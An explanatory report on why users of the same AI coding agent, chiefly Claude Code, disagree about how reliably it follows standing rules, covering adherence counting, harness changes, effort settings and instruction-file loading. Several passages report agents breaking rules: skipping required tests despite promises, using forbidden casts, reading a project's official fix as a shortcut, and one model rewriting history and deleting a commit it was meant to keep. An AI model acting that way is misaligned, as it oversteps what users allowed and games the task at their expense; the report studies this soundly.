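# Why users of the same AI agent report such different reliability in following instructions

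## Standing rules for agents and what counts as following one

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it open files, run programs, search the web, and keep working until a job is done. People who use an agent regularly tend to give it standing rules, which are instructions meant to apply to every task. A programmer might want the agent to run the project's tests before every commit (a saved and labelled change to the code). Users disagree sharply about how well agents follow such rules, even when they use the same product. Most of the public evidence dates from 2026 and concerns coding agents, so any conclusions drawn from it about agents for email or shopping are inferences.

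Two users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, disagree about how reliably it follows instructions. In *How to Get the Most Out of Claude Code*, the software engineer Maguire (2026) describes using it daily on production software and reports that Claude follows his file of rules "most of the time". He considers such a file, when done well, the biggest influence a user has on quality. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that Stella Laurenzo, who holds that position at the chipmaker, had complained in April on the product's public GitHub page that Claude had done better in January, now ignored instructions, and could not be trusted with complex engineering.

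The contrast is even stranger between two users who built their rules in the same way. The programmer Hashimoto (2026), in *My AI Adoption Journey*, adds a rule each time an agent does something he dislikes, and says that this "almost completely resolved" the bad behaviours. (He had used both Claude Code and another agent, Amp, and does not single out either.) DavidAI311 (2026), in *I Wrote 200 Lines of Rules for Claude Code*, also based every line on a dated incident, but concluded that Claude had ignored them all. Yet the post ends with advice to expect 80% compliance. Maguire's "most of the time" might also mean 80%. Neither gives a count, so the satisfied user and the furious one may have seen much the same behaviour.

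Reports may differ because agents behave differently for different people, because people describe the same behaviour differently, or both. Separating these causes requires a definition of following a rule, which first requires some vocabulary.

### How a rule reaches the model

Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, compares the model to a brain and the software around it to a body, and uses "agent" only for the software. Hashimoto defines an agent as a model that can chat and act in a loop, which covers both. This report uses Hashimoto's definition because users always use the two together. The software alone is the harness. It includes the system prompt (the maker's standing text), the tools, the settings, and the code that determines which files the model sees.

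A model gets information about a project only through text. Its context is all the text available to it at a given step. The context grows during the work because every message, every file the agent opens and every command's output goes into it. A session is one continuous run of work that starts with a fresh context. The next session starts without any of the text from the last one. A programmer's blog post, *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract* (techtrenches.dev), compares each reset to hiring a new employee.

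Instruction files and memory carry rules from one session to the next. An instruction file is a text file of standing rules that the harness loads. Claude Code reads one named CLAUDE.md, and many coding agents read one named AGENTS.md. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) lists typical contents, including where the code is, which commands to run and what must be true before a change is complete. The format is ordinary text with headings, and no section is required. Memory consists of notes that the agent or the user keeps between sessions, which the harness loads or the agent looks up later. In the incident that prompted DavidAI311's post, the user had filed a note on a useful tool a week earlier, but the agent ran several web searches for such tools without opening the notes.

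When a long session fills the context, the harness replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary. This is called compaction, and Anthropic's guide warns that it can lose important details.

Suppose a CLAUDE.md file contains the line "Run npm test before committing", which Anthropic gives as an example of a well-written rule. (The command `npm test` starts the tests of a JavaScript project.) When the user opens a session, the harness copies the file into the context. The user asks for a fix to a bug in how the program reads dates. The model replies with text that includes a request to use a tool, for example to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the context and passes everything back to the model, which writes the next request. After perhaps twenty such rounds, the bug is fixed, and the model's next request could be `npm test` or `git commit`. The line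 from CLAUDE.md, which is still in the context, only makes `npm test` more likely, and if the model writes `git commit` instead, the harness runs that command.

Anthropic's documentation therefore describes these files as context, not "enforced configuration". Enforcing a rule requires an outside check, such as a hook, which is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point. A hook can block the commit regardless of what the model has written.

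A rule can thus be in the model's context and still have no effect. The techtrenches.dev author had three rules about types, the labels that fix what kind of data a piece of code handles. When Claude Opus 4.6 found that types did not match across three files, it used a cast, a command to treat data as another type, instead of correcting the files. Asked why, the model quoted all three rules word for word and admitted the breach. The quotation is good evidence that the rules were in the context by then. But the model wrote its admission afterwards, in answer to an accusing question, so the admission is weak evidence of what went wrong.

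### Opportunities and the adherence rate

An opportunity is an occasion on which a given rule applies and the agent can either follow it or break it. The adherence rate is a simple fraction:

adherence rate = opportunities on which the agent followed the rule ÷ all opportunities

Every commit is an opportunity to follow or break the testing rule, but even a rule this plain needs some interpretation before anyone can count breaches. If an agent runs the tests, edits one more file and then commits, it has broken the rule, because the sensible reading is that the tests must run after the last change to the code. If the tests fail and the agent commits anyway, it has followed the rule as written, which only requires running the tests, even if the user dislikes the result. Other rules are far harder to score. *Agent Guidelines for Rust Code Quality* (minimaxir, 2026), an instruction file for the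 programming language Rust, contains the line "All code you write MUST be fully optimized", and two careful readers could disagree about whether almost any piece of code complies.

Adherence is easily confused with task success, and an experiment by Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, pulls them apart. Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, then added a feature to each. In the runs without any further guidance, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file. Codex CLI went so far as to rewrite the existing code to match it in 20 of 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's own tests then failed. Judged by adherence to the file, those 17 runs were exemplary. (The 90% is no estimate of adherence in general, since each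 run was a single feature in a project built around one clash of conventions.)

The opposite can also happen, when agents complete their tasks but the effects of a rule go unnoticed. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Assunção (2026) analysed 732 runs on 22 maintenance tasks and found that agents acted on outdated instructions when these were relevant to the task, then generally recovered from the resulting errors. When the file gave an outdated command for running the tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about two more tool calls per run than it did with the right command, an increase of a third that a count of completed tasks would not show. Assunção detected no such difference for the other two outdated instructions.

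An agent that commits without running the tests has broken the rule even if its code is flawless. Praise for an agent's output is therefore weak evidence that it follows instructions. The Chain of Thought podcast episode *250,000 Lines of Code/Week* features Anush Elangovan, a vice-president at AMD who runs 10 to 12 Claude Code agents in parallel and used them to rewrite a 25-year-old project in one night. His experience doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Laurenzo, a colleague at AMD who uses the same product, because a person can be delighted with that much code and have hardly any standing rules for the agents to break.

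Complying with a one-off request is different from following a standing rule. The techtrenches.dev author went back from Opus 4.6 to the older Opus 4.5 after "two rule violations in one day". One was the cast. The other concerned a written specification for a single feature, which called for one extra field in a message from the server. The agent instead built a workaround that contacted the server again after every chat message. This was a real failure, and the author minds missed specifications more than missed rules. But the specification applied only to that task, so the agent broke one standing rule that day, not two.

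### Three figures from one log

Even with the definition fixed, the same record of work can support very different claims. Suppose an agent works for ten sessions under three rules. It must indent files correctly, run the tests before each commit, and ask permission before adding an outside software library. It indented 78 of the 80 files it edited correctly, ran the tests before 12 of its 16 commits, and asked permission for two of the four libraries it added. The eight breaches fall in six of the ten sessions.

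| Unit of counting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 92 followed out of 100 | 92% |
| Rule (average over the three rules) | (97.5% + 75% + 50%) ÷ 3 | 74% |
| Session (any breach counts as failure) | 4 of 10 without a breach | 40% |

All three results are correct. The opportunity count gives the most weight to the rule that comes up most often, here the easy one about indentation. Averaging over rules gives four library additions the same weight as eighty edits. The session count depends heavily on how many opportunities each session contains. If an agent follows the rules with probability *p* at each opportunity, independently of the others, a session with *n* opportunities has no breach with probability *pⁿ*. If the agent gets 98% of opportunities right, a user whose sessions each contain five opportunities will see no breach in about 90% of them, while a user of the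 same agent whose sessions each contain fifty will see no breach in about 36%.

Real breaches probably come in clusters, which makes clean sessions somewhat more common than the formula predicts. Leth (2026), in *Claude Code rules, hooks and skills, and how I set mine up*, describes Claude drifting from a workflow rule that it had followed earlier in the same session. That session counts as a failure when reliability is measured by session, although Claude may have followed the rule most of the times it applied.

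People who complain publicly seldom specify what they are counting. The techtrenches.dev author still catches violations every week, but across thousands of supervised sessions the violation rate could be very low, or high if many go unnoticed. The same post cites a result from AGENTIF, a Tsinghua University benchmark, that the best models followed fewer than 30% of instructions "perfectly". That wording suggests an all-or-nothing score, which is not meaningfully comparable with Maguire's "most of the time".

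### Rules that never applied, and rules that needed a reminder

If a session contains no commits, the testing rule has no chance to apply. Its adherence rate for that session is zero divided by zero, so the session has to be left out when scoring that rule. Counting the rule as followed would inflate the score of any agent whose user keeps a long file of rarely relevant rules, and of any agent that leaves every commit to the user. Hashimoto's kind of evidence has the same problem. When a bad behaviour stops after he adds a line, the agent may have followed the line, or the situation may not have come up again.

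Counting compliance with a prohibition takes more care. An agent technically complies with a rule against casts in every line of code that contains none, so counting every line would put almost any agent near 100%. A useful count includes only the occasions when the task gave the agent some reason to do the forbidden thing, such as the mismatch between the three files.

Reminders are the more common difficulty. An agent commits without testing, the user writes "did you run the tests?", and the agent runs them. The agent's opportunity to follow the rule was the commit, so under the definition it broke the rule, and running the tests afterwards was compliance with a one-off request. DavidAI311 had a similar rule requiring the agent to prove that it had saved a file, and summed up its record as "Only works when I ask". A reminder may also wear off quickly. In a Hacker News post, *Tell HN*, a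 user described a hook that told Claude to run tests before it stopped work. Claude skipped the tests, acknowledged the lapse, promised to follow the hook from then on, and ignored it again a few turns later.

A reminder that arrives before the commit is harder to classify. The agent follows the rule, but perhaps only because the user has just repeated it. A careful log would record prompted adherence separately, since including it can change the adherence rate considerably. If an agent makes 20 commits, testing before 12 of them unprompted and before another 5 because the user reminded it, its adherence rate is 60% if prompted cases don't count and 85% if they do. Someone who types "and run the tests" out of habit will remember the higher rate and may credit it to the instruction file.

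Differences in how users count compliance are only one possible source of the conflicting reports. Users of the same product may be running different models or harness versions. They keep their rules in different places, word their instruction files differently and give the agent different tasks. Some rules are harder to follow than others, and some users work in much longer sessions. Users also differ in what they notice and whether they post about it.

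## Whether two users of one product are running the same agent

One user of Claude Code may praise it while another complains that it ignores instructions. Whether they are running the same agent depends on how strictly "same" is defined. Each condition in this list includes the ones above it.

1. Same product name: both people use something called Claude Code.
2. Same model: the same version of the same model answers both of them, and the servers run it correctly.
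3. Same harness version: both have the same release, with the same features turned on.
4. Same settings: both use the same effort level, permissions and extensions.
5. Same context: at each step, the model receives the same text.

Two people almost never meet the fifth condition outside an experiment. Even if they did, their results could differ, because a model generates each piece of text partly at random.

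Most public reports establish only the first condition. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quotes one of the more informative reports, in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude Code "ignores instructions, and repeats mistakes" even though he had set its effort to the maximum. The quotation includes the product and one setting, but not the model, the version, or whether he was working in a new or old session, which turned out to matter a great deal that spring.

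Even a user who names a model may be wrong about which one is running. Claude Code lets people pick a model by a short alias such as `sonnet`. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, in November 2026 that alias selected Sonnet 5.5 for customers connected directly to Anthropic, and Sonnet 4.5 for those using the cloud services Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry. For people who never chose a model, the default depended on their account. Just before version 2.1.280, it was Sonnet 5 on the Pro plan and Opus 5, a larger model, on the more expensive Max plan.

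The model can also change in the middle of a session. The `opusplan` setting uses Opus for planning and Sonnet for carrying out the plan. If a safety classifier (a program that screens requests) flags an Opus 5.5 request as related to cybersecurity, Claude Code reruns it on the older Opus 4.8 and, by default, keeps using that model until the user switches back. Claude Code shows a notice when it switches. This can happen on the first request, which includes the instruction file, so a project about network security may trigger the classifier before the user has asked for anything unusual.

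Harness versions change faster than most users realise. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five open-source harnesses. In an example session they reproduce, the harness updates without the user doing anything. Two installations with the same version number can also differ, because makers turn some features on and off from their own servers. Before version 2.1.242 of Claude Code, for instance, a change of effort level sometimes took effect only after the current turn had finished, and this was always the case in sessions that didn't fetch these server settings.

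### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the harness. Its postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, gives dates for each change.

| Change | In effect | Models | Who met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who kept the default |
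| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Users of these models generally |

The effort setting controls how much work the model does on a request. Anthropic had launched Opus 4.6 in February with effort set to high, but some users found that it thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The company's tests of medium effort showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, so it made medium the default. This did not affect users who had already chosen high. Most people kept the new default, even after Anthropic added notices about how to change it. Nolan reports that subscribers to the Pro versions of the Claude desktop app and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could not change the level.

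Anthropic intended the second change to make old sessions cheaper to resume. When a user came back after an hour or more, the harness was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it repeated the deletion on every later turn and kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was partway through using a tool, even the reasoning behind that action disappeared. Claude still had a record of what it had done, but less and less of why, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tool.

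How often a user encountered this bug depended on their working habits. Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 sessions he had left open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in these stale sessions than in recent ones. Someone who opens a new session for every task and finishes it without a break would never have encountered the bug.

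The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had found no problem. The company later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line.

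As a result, users had different problems at different times. On 3 April, a user running Opus 4.6 at the default effort had both of the first two problems if they reopened a session from the day before. A colleague who had set effort to high and started a new session that morning had neither. A company that called the model directly through the API, Anthropic's interface for programmers, never had any of the three. Between 10 and 16 April, nobody with an up-to-date harness had any of them, although Nolan's article on the backlash appeared on 14 April.

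Anthropic gives several reasons for its slowness. In early March, it found the complaints hard to tell apart from the normal variation in user feedback. Its promise to have more staff use the exact public version suggests that too few were doing so. The idle-session bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test because it appeared only in sessions that had sat unused for an hour. An unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested external builds. Finding the cause then took more than a week. The first set of evaluations was evidently too narrow to catch the effect of the brevity line.

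The postmortem concerns quality in general. Claude Code may well have broken more standing rules that spring, but Anthropic published no adherence rate that would show how many more. The three changes would probably have affected rules differently. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) recommends a higher effort level when Claude has skipped a file or left the tests unrun, so lower effort could easily have reduced compliance with a rule about running tests. The idle-session bug deleted reasoning but left the instruction file in place, so it would have done more harm where following a rule depended on remembering an earlier decision. The brevity line might have conflicted with any rule requiring Claude to explain its steps.

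The three changes also do not account for every complaint. Papailiopoulos had set effort to the maximum, so the lowered default did not affect him. The idle-session bug could have caused his trouble if he was returning to old sessions. According to Nolan's summary, Laurenzo's analysis found that the agent shifted from reading files first to editing first between late February and early March, but the earliest of the three changes came on 4 March. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the full reasoning from view without reducing it. He also said that Opus 4.6 had introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason, in early February. Her comparison with January may therefore span a change of model as well as changes in the harness.

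To prevent a repeat, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that might trade away intelligence. This should limit the damage from a bad change, but during a rollout some users have the change and others don't, so their reports will be even harder to compare.

### Faults on the servers in 2025

Two users with the same model, version and settings can still get different results if the maker's servers malfunction. This happened to Claude in August and early September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's postmortem, describes three faults. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second was a wrong setting that corrupted some output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 between 25 and 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September.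 The third was an error in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips, which affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The 16% was the share affected in the worst hour. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident log, describes the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests between 5 August and 4 September only as "a small percentage", which rose from 29 August. The 16% is also a share of requests, and the share of users affected could have been very different. If the fault had hit requests at random, more than 80% of people who sent ten requests in that hour would have had at least one go wrong. If it had kept hitting the same people, a minority would have had many requests go wrong and most users would have noticed nothing.

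The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the symptoms differed by platform and model, that internal checks missed them at first, and that some users suspected Anthropic of throttling results or secretly changing its models. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand. Unlike the changes of 2026, these faults also affected API customers. Running the same task through the API would therefore have been a useful way to check for a problem in Claude Code in April 2026, but would have been misleading in August 2025.

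### What users choose for themselves

Of the settings a user controls, effort probably has the most direct effect on how well the agent follows instructions. According to Anthropic's guide, the effort level affects how long Claude thinks, how many files it reads, how much it checks, and how far it goes before coming back to the user. Anthropic's training material for its chat and office products lists missed instructions as a sign of too little effort, and doing more than the user asked as a sign of too much.

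Raising effort might therefore make Claude follow some rules more reliably and others less. At high effort Claude runs more tests, which makes it more likely to follow the rule about testing before a commit. But in Anthropic's tests of two recent models, it also made more choices on its own at high effort, while at low effort it is more inclined to ask the user. Claude could therefore break a rule that requires permission before adding a software library more often at high effort. This is an inference from general descriptions, and Anthropic gives no adherence rates by effort level.

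Two users with the same effort label may not be running the agent at the same effort. Anthropic calibrates the scale separately for each model, so "medium" does not mean the same thing across models. An employer can cap the level, and a skill, which is a packaged set of instructions for a particular kind of task, can set its own level while it runs. The level can also change when the settings file doesn't. Someone who had saved "high" in the older form of the setting and then moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would start at medium, because Claude Code ignores that older entry in a user's own file when it runs the newer model.

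Permission modes determine what the agent may do without asking. If the agent tries to run `git commit` before the tests have run, a user who approves every command can stop it, but one who has waived approval will find out only afterward, if at all. The mode can also change which model is used. A session on Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models listed, normally switches to Sonnet in plan mode.

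People who run Claude Code headless, as a step in a script with nobody watching, are more likely to miss a change of model. Claude Code normally warns when a requested model is due to retire or when it has substituted a newer one, but it omits this warning if the script's output is set to JSON. If a user has chosen to approve each model switch after a flagged request, an interactive session pauses for approval, while a headless one ends the turn with a refusal.

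Extensions add tools, text and outside checks, any of which might interfere with a rule. To find out whether they do, Anthropic suggests starting Claude Code in safe mode, which turns off plugins, hooks, connections to outside tools and instruction files, but keeps the chosen model and permissions. If the problem disappears, one of the disabled items caused it. This test is awkward for rule-following because it also turns off the instruction files that contain the rules. The user would have to type the rule into the conversation, and would then be testing a one-off request rather than a standing rule.

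### How much the differences matter

The choice of model has a measurable effect on adherence. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, gave 12 models 60 coding tasks and scored each rule wherever it applied, which amounts to an adherence rate. The rates ran from 72.1% to 85.9%. Among Anthropic's models, Haiku 4.5 followed 79.0% of applicable rules, Sonnet 4.6 82.5% and Opus 4.7 85.9%. At those rates, a user of Haiku 4.5 would see 21 breaches in a hundred opportunities, and a user of Opus 4.7 about 14. (Another model judged most of the cases, and the uncertainty is too large to separate neighbours in the ranking.)

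Evidence on adherence under different harnesses is weaker. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in three harnesses, Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 84% of the checks in Claude Code, 89% in Kilo and 95% in Droid. But the harnesses were probably not tested on the same tasks. The model's overall score was 86%, and with the same tasks it would have been close to the average of the three, about 89%. The ranking also depends on what is counted. Opus 4.5 passed a larger share of individual checks in Kilo than in Claude Code, but it completed a smaller share of tasks without failing any check, 20% against 28%.

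Cleaner comparisons exist for task success. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest bug-fixing tasks, swapping the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks from pass to fail or the reverse, the same share as rerunning an identical set-up. Swapping the model changed the outcome of 26%.

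The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 percentage points on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it did not continue responses that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. So a user's claim that one harness is better may not hold for someone using a different model.

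*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) seems to contradict this, because it compares seven harnesses on three models and one harness, Hermes Agent, came first on all three. Liu and Han object to an earlier comparison from the same benchmark, in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that connects it to the tests) and 73.4% with the full one. Some of the apparent effect of a harness may therefore come from how well the testers connected it.

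Other comparisons generally find that the model matters more, although the harness sometimes matters a lot. On medical tasks, *MedicalHarness* (2026) attributes 58% of the variation in results to the model, 12% to the harness, 12% to particular combinations of the two, and 18% to differences between repeated runs. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which covers long AI research tasks, changing the harness altered each model's best score in three attempts by at most 0.035, but its average score by as much as 0.055. The average is closer to what a user experiences, because most people run a task once. Across the ten models and seven harnesses in *Harness-Bench* (2026), the stronger models varied less between harnesses on one measure of success, but not on a measure that counted only full credit.

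A harness can matter much more when the context is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness with the context limited to 20,480 tokens, the word fragments that models process. One configuration kept the whole conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the context filled, and also intervened when the agent stalled or repeated itself. The second configuration solved 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 for the first. Most current Claude models have room for a million tokens, so few Claude Code users would see a difference this large.

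Many updates to a harness can have little effect on an agent's success rate. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one fixed model on 50 tasks. Results rose and fell without any significant improvement, while token use nearly doubled. With so few tasks, chance probably accounts for some of the variation in results. Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks would reveal a 13-point difference only about half the time, and that detecting a 5-point difference four times in five would take 445 tasks. If Anthropic's 3% drop means three percentage points, no individual user could have established it from ordinary work.

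Effort has clearer effects on how an agent works than on whether it succeeds. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight models at different effort levels with the harness kept fixed. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, every model failed some tasks at its highest level that it had solved at its lowest. When effort went from high to extra high, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved five tasks it had failed before and failed eight it had solved. However, each task ran only once per level, and in a follow-up with four runs, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance. A user who sees a failure after raising the effort therefore learns very little about the setting's effect.

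The effort setting also changes how a model behaves. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both the lowest and highest effort, its average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. GPT-5.6-sol took more shortcuts at higher effort. When the official fix was available in a project's history, it read the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high. In another task, GLM-5.2 did more checking at maximum effort but also rewrote the project's history and removed a commit it was supposed to preserve, while its lower-effort run passed. A user whose rules require checking could reasonably report that more effort made the agent follow instructions better, while a user whose rules forbid such side effects could report that it made the agent worse.

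Among the experiments on harness swaps, updates and effort levels, only the uneven comparison by Ding and colleagues measured whether agents followed users' standing rules. An agent can complete a task while breaking rules, so a harness swap that leaves the success rate unchanged could still change how often the agent follows those rules.

### Two arguments that assume too much

Satisfied users often answer complaints with an argument along these lines:

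1. Other people report that Claude Code follows their rules.
2. They are running the same agent as you.
3. If the same agent follows their rules and not yours, the cause is something you are doing.
4. Therefore, the fault is yours.

We can grant the first premise, although few of these users count anything. It is very hard to define "the same agent" so that the second and third premises are both true. If it means only the same product, the third premise fails, because the cause might be an employer's cap on effort, a different default model or a faulty server. If it means the same product with the same settings and context, the second premise is false for almost any two users. Even where a user's own habits are the cause, "fault" may be the wrong word, since Willison, for example, did nothing wrong by leaving his sessions open overnight.

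A user's own setup can still be the reason an agent ignores an instruction. According to Anthropic's troubleshooting guide, the usual causes are a file that did not load, a file that loaded from an unexpected place, or another file that overrode it. A user can check for these, but other people's success with the same product is poor evidence that one of them is to blame.

Dissatisfied users have their own version:

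1. Claude Code follows my rules less often than it used to.
2. I have changed nothing.
3. If I have changed nothing, the model must have changed.
4. Therefore, Anthropic has weakened the model.

The third premise failed in spring 2026, when many users were right that something had got worse, but the cause was the harness. Willison concluded that the models "were not to blame". It also failed in 2025, when the cause was the servers that ran the models. Ben Sghaier and colleagues find that people who see an agent deteriorate after a harness update consistently blame the model. The second premise is also less certain than it seems, since a harness can update itself and an alias can start to point to a different model. The first may only reflect a few sessions that went badly by chance.

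The distinction between model and harness may seem like a technicality, though, to a user who never opened the effort menu. Anthropic knowingly chose a default that had scored slightly lower in its own tests, and everyone who kept that default had a weaker agent for about five weeks. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models, and the lowered default is consistent with that, because most people who chose high effort could still use the same model at that setting.

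## Where a rule is kept: project file, memory or outside check

Suppose two colleagues run the same model in the same version of Claude Code with the same settings, and both want it to run the tests before every commit. One has written the rule in the project's CLAUDE.md file, while the other told Claude last week to remember it. They may get different results, because a rule can be in any of four states, and where a user keeps it affects which state it reaches.

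A stored rule is text saved somewhere, such as in a file on disk. A loaded rule is in the model's context. The model may then treat the text as an instruction to obey rather than as background information. An enforced rule has an outside check behind it.

A user can check directly whether a rule is stored, loaded or enforced, but can only infer from the model's behaviour whether it treats the rule as an instruction. That inference can be wrong, because models often do what a rule requires without having seen it. The four states don't have to occur in order. For example, a hook can block an untested commit even if no file contains the rule.

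### What Claude Code loads, and when

Anthropic's documentation gives the following order for Claude Code.

| Where the rule is | When its text enters the context |
|---|---|
| Organisation's file, installed on every employee's machine | At the start of the session, before the other files |
| User's own file, which covers all of that user's projects | At the start, after the organisation's file |
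| Project's CLAUDE.md, shared with everyone who works on the code | At the start, after the user's file |
| CLAUDE.local.md, a private file for one project | At the start, directly after the CLAUDE.md in the same folder |
| File in a subfolder, or a rule limited to certain files | When Claude reads or changes a matching file |
| Notes that Claude writes for itself (auto memory) | An index at the start, the notes themselves when Claude opens them |
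| Any other document in the project | When Claude opens it |
| Hook or permission setting | Works without entering the context |

Claude Code joins these files, and a later file does not override an earlier one. If a user's private file specifies four-space indentation and the project's file specifies two, Claude may follow either. A colleague with no private file would find that Claude follows the same project rule more reliably, because there is no conflicting rule.

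The folder where someone starts Claude Code also affects when it loads their rules. Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in that folder and every folder above it at the start, but loads a subfolder's file only when Claude works on something there. If a project has a `backend` subfolder with its own CLAUDE.md, a developer who starts in `backend` has those rules from the first message. A developer who starts in the project's top folder gets them only after Claude has opened or changed a file in `backend`, which may be too late for a rule against creating new files there.

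Size limits differ by location. Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md of up to 4 MiB in full at the start of a session, which is far more than anyone would write by hand, and skips a larger file completely. Anthropic recommends staying under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence, although *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports no detectable effect of length or position in 1,650 sessions. Since version 2.1.309, files that load on demand have had a tighter limit of 40,000 characters for models with room for 200,000 tokens, and 150,000 characters for most models with room for a million. Claude receives only the beginning of a file that exceeds this limit, with a note suggesting that it read the rest.

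The index of Claude's own notes has the tightest limit. Claude Code loads only its first 200 lines or 25 KB, whichever comes first. It would therefore load a rule on line 250 of the project's CLAUDE.md but not one on line 250 of the index.

Small mistakes can also keep a rule out of the context. Claude Code removes HTML comments from a CLAUDE.md before loading it, so a rule inside a comment never reaches the model. If the file imports another from outside the project, Claude Code asks for approval only once. If the user declines, the imported rules stay out of every later session. Users can find most of these problems in a few seconds with the command `/context all`, which lists the files that loaded at the start.

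OpenAI's Codex CLI uses a similar order. It puts the user's own AGENTS.md first and the project's AGENTS.md second, in a single message, according to Xu and Wu, who ran the experiment on outdated instruction files. For a mixed team, the main difference is the file name.

### A repository with only an AGENTS.md

Until September 2026, Claude Code did not load AGENTS.md by default. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with nine small tasks that each depended on one rule, running each task four times. Claude Code obeyed the rules in 32 of 36 runs when they were in CLAUDE.md, but in only 14 when they were in AGENTS.md.

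Those 14 runs show that following a rule doesn't prove an agent has read the file containing it. One rule banned a risky Python function, and Claude avoided the function in all four runs, whichever file contained the ban. A different model, running in the Aider harness, also avoided it every time without having seen any of the rules. A user whose AGENTS.md had never loaded could easily have taken compliance with such a rule as proof that Claude was following the file.

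In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) reports that Claude Code began supporting AGENTS.md on 18 September 2026. In October, he counted instruction files in 22,854 popular GitHub repositories. Of the 6,006 that had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top folder, 2,566 (43%) had only AGENTS.md. Older versions of Claude Code would not have loaded the rules in those projects unless the user had set up a workaround.

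Another 2,388 repositories had both files, and in 1,540 of these CLAUDE.md refers to AGENTS.md. Whether the reference works depends on its form. An import makes Claude Code load the second file automatically. A sentence telling Claude to read AGENTS.md works only if Claude opens it. A symbolic link, which makes one file name stand for another, can fail on Windows, where the version-control program Git may replace it with a one-line text file, so Mac and Windows users of the same repository could have different rules. In 598 repositories the two files have separate content, so people using Claude Code and people using Codex may be working under different rules even when everything loads correctly.

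Claude Code has supported AGENTS.md since version 2.1.277. By default, it reads the file only if there is no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or any folder above it, not counting the user's own file for all projects. Adding a CLAUDE.local.md, even with a single private note, therefore stops Claude Code from loading the team's rules in AGENTS.md. Before version 2.1.281, some sessions read only CLAUDE.md, including some on Amazon Bedrock and some with usage reporting turned off.

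A team in October 2026 might have only one instruction file, an AGENTS.md containing the rule about testing before a commit. Codex would load the rule for one developer, and the latest Claude Code would load it for a second. Claude Code wouldn't load it for a third who hadn't updated since August, or for a fourth who was up to date but kept private notes in CLAUDE.local.md. The third and fourth might complain that Claude ignores the team's rules, which would puzzle the second, since all three use the same product on the same repository. Before version 2.1.280, checking could have added to the confusion, because the commands that list loaded files left out an AGENTS.md that Claude had read directly.

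### Why a model may obey one text over another

How closely a model follows a rule depends partly on what else is in the context and how the harness introduces each text. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message after the system prompt, under a preamble telling the model that the instructions override its default behaviour and that it "MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex puts AGENTS.md in the same kind of message and marks it as instructions, but without the emphatic wording. The project's code reaches the model as the output of a tool that opens files.

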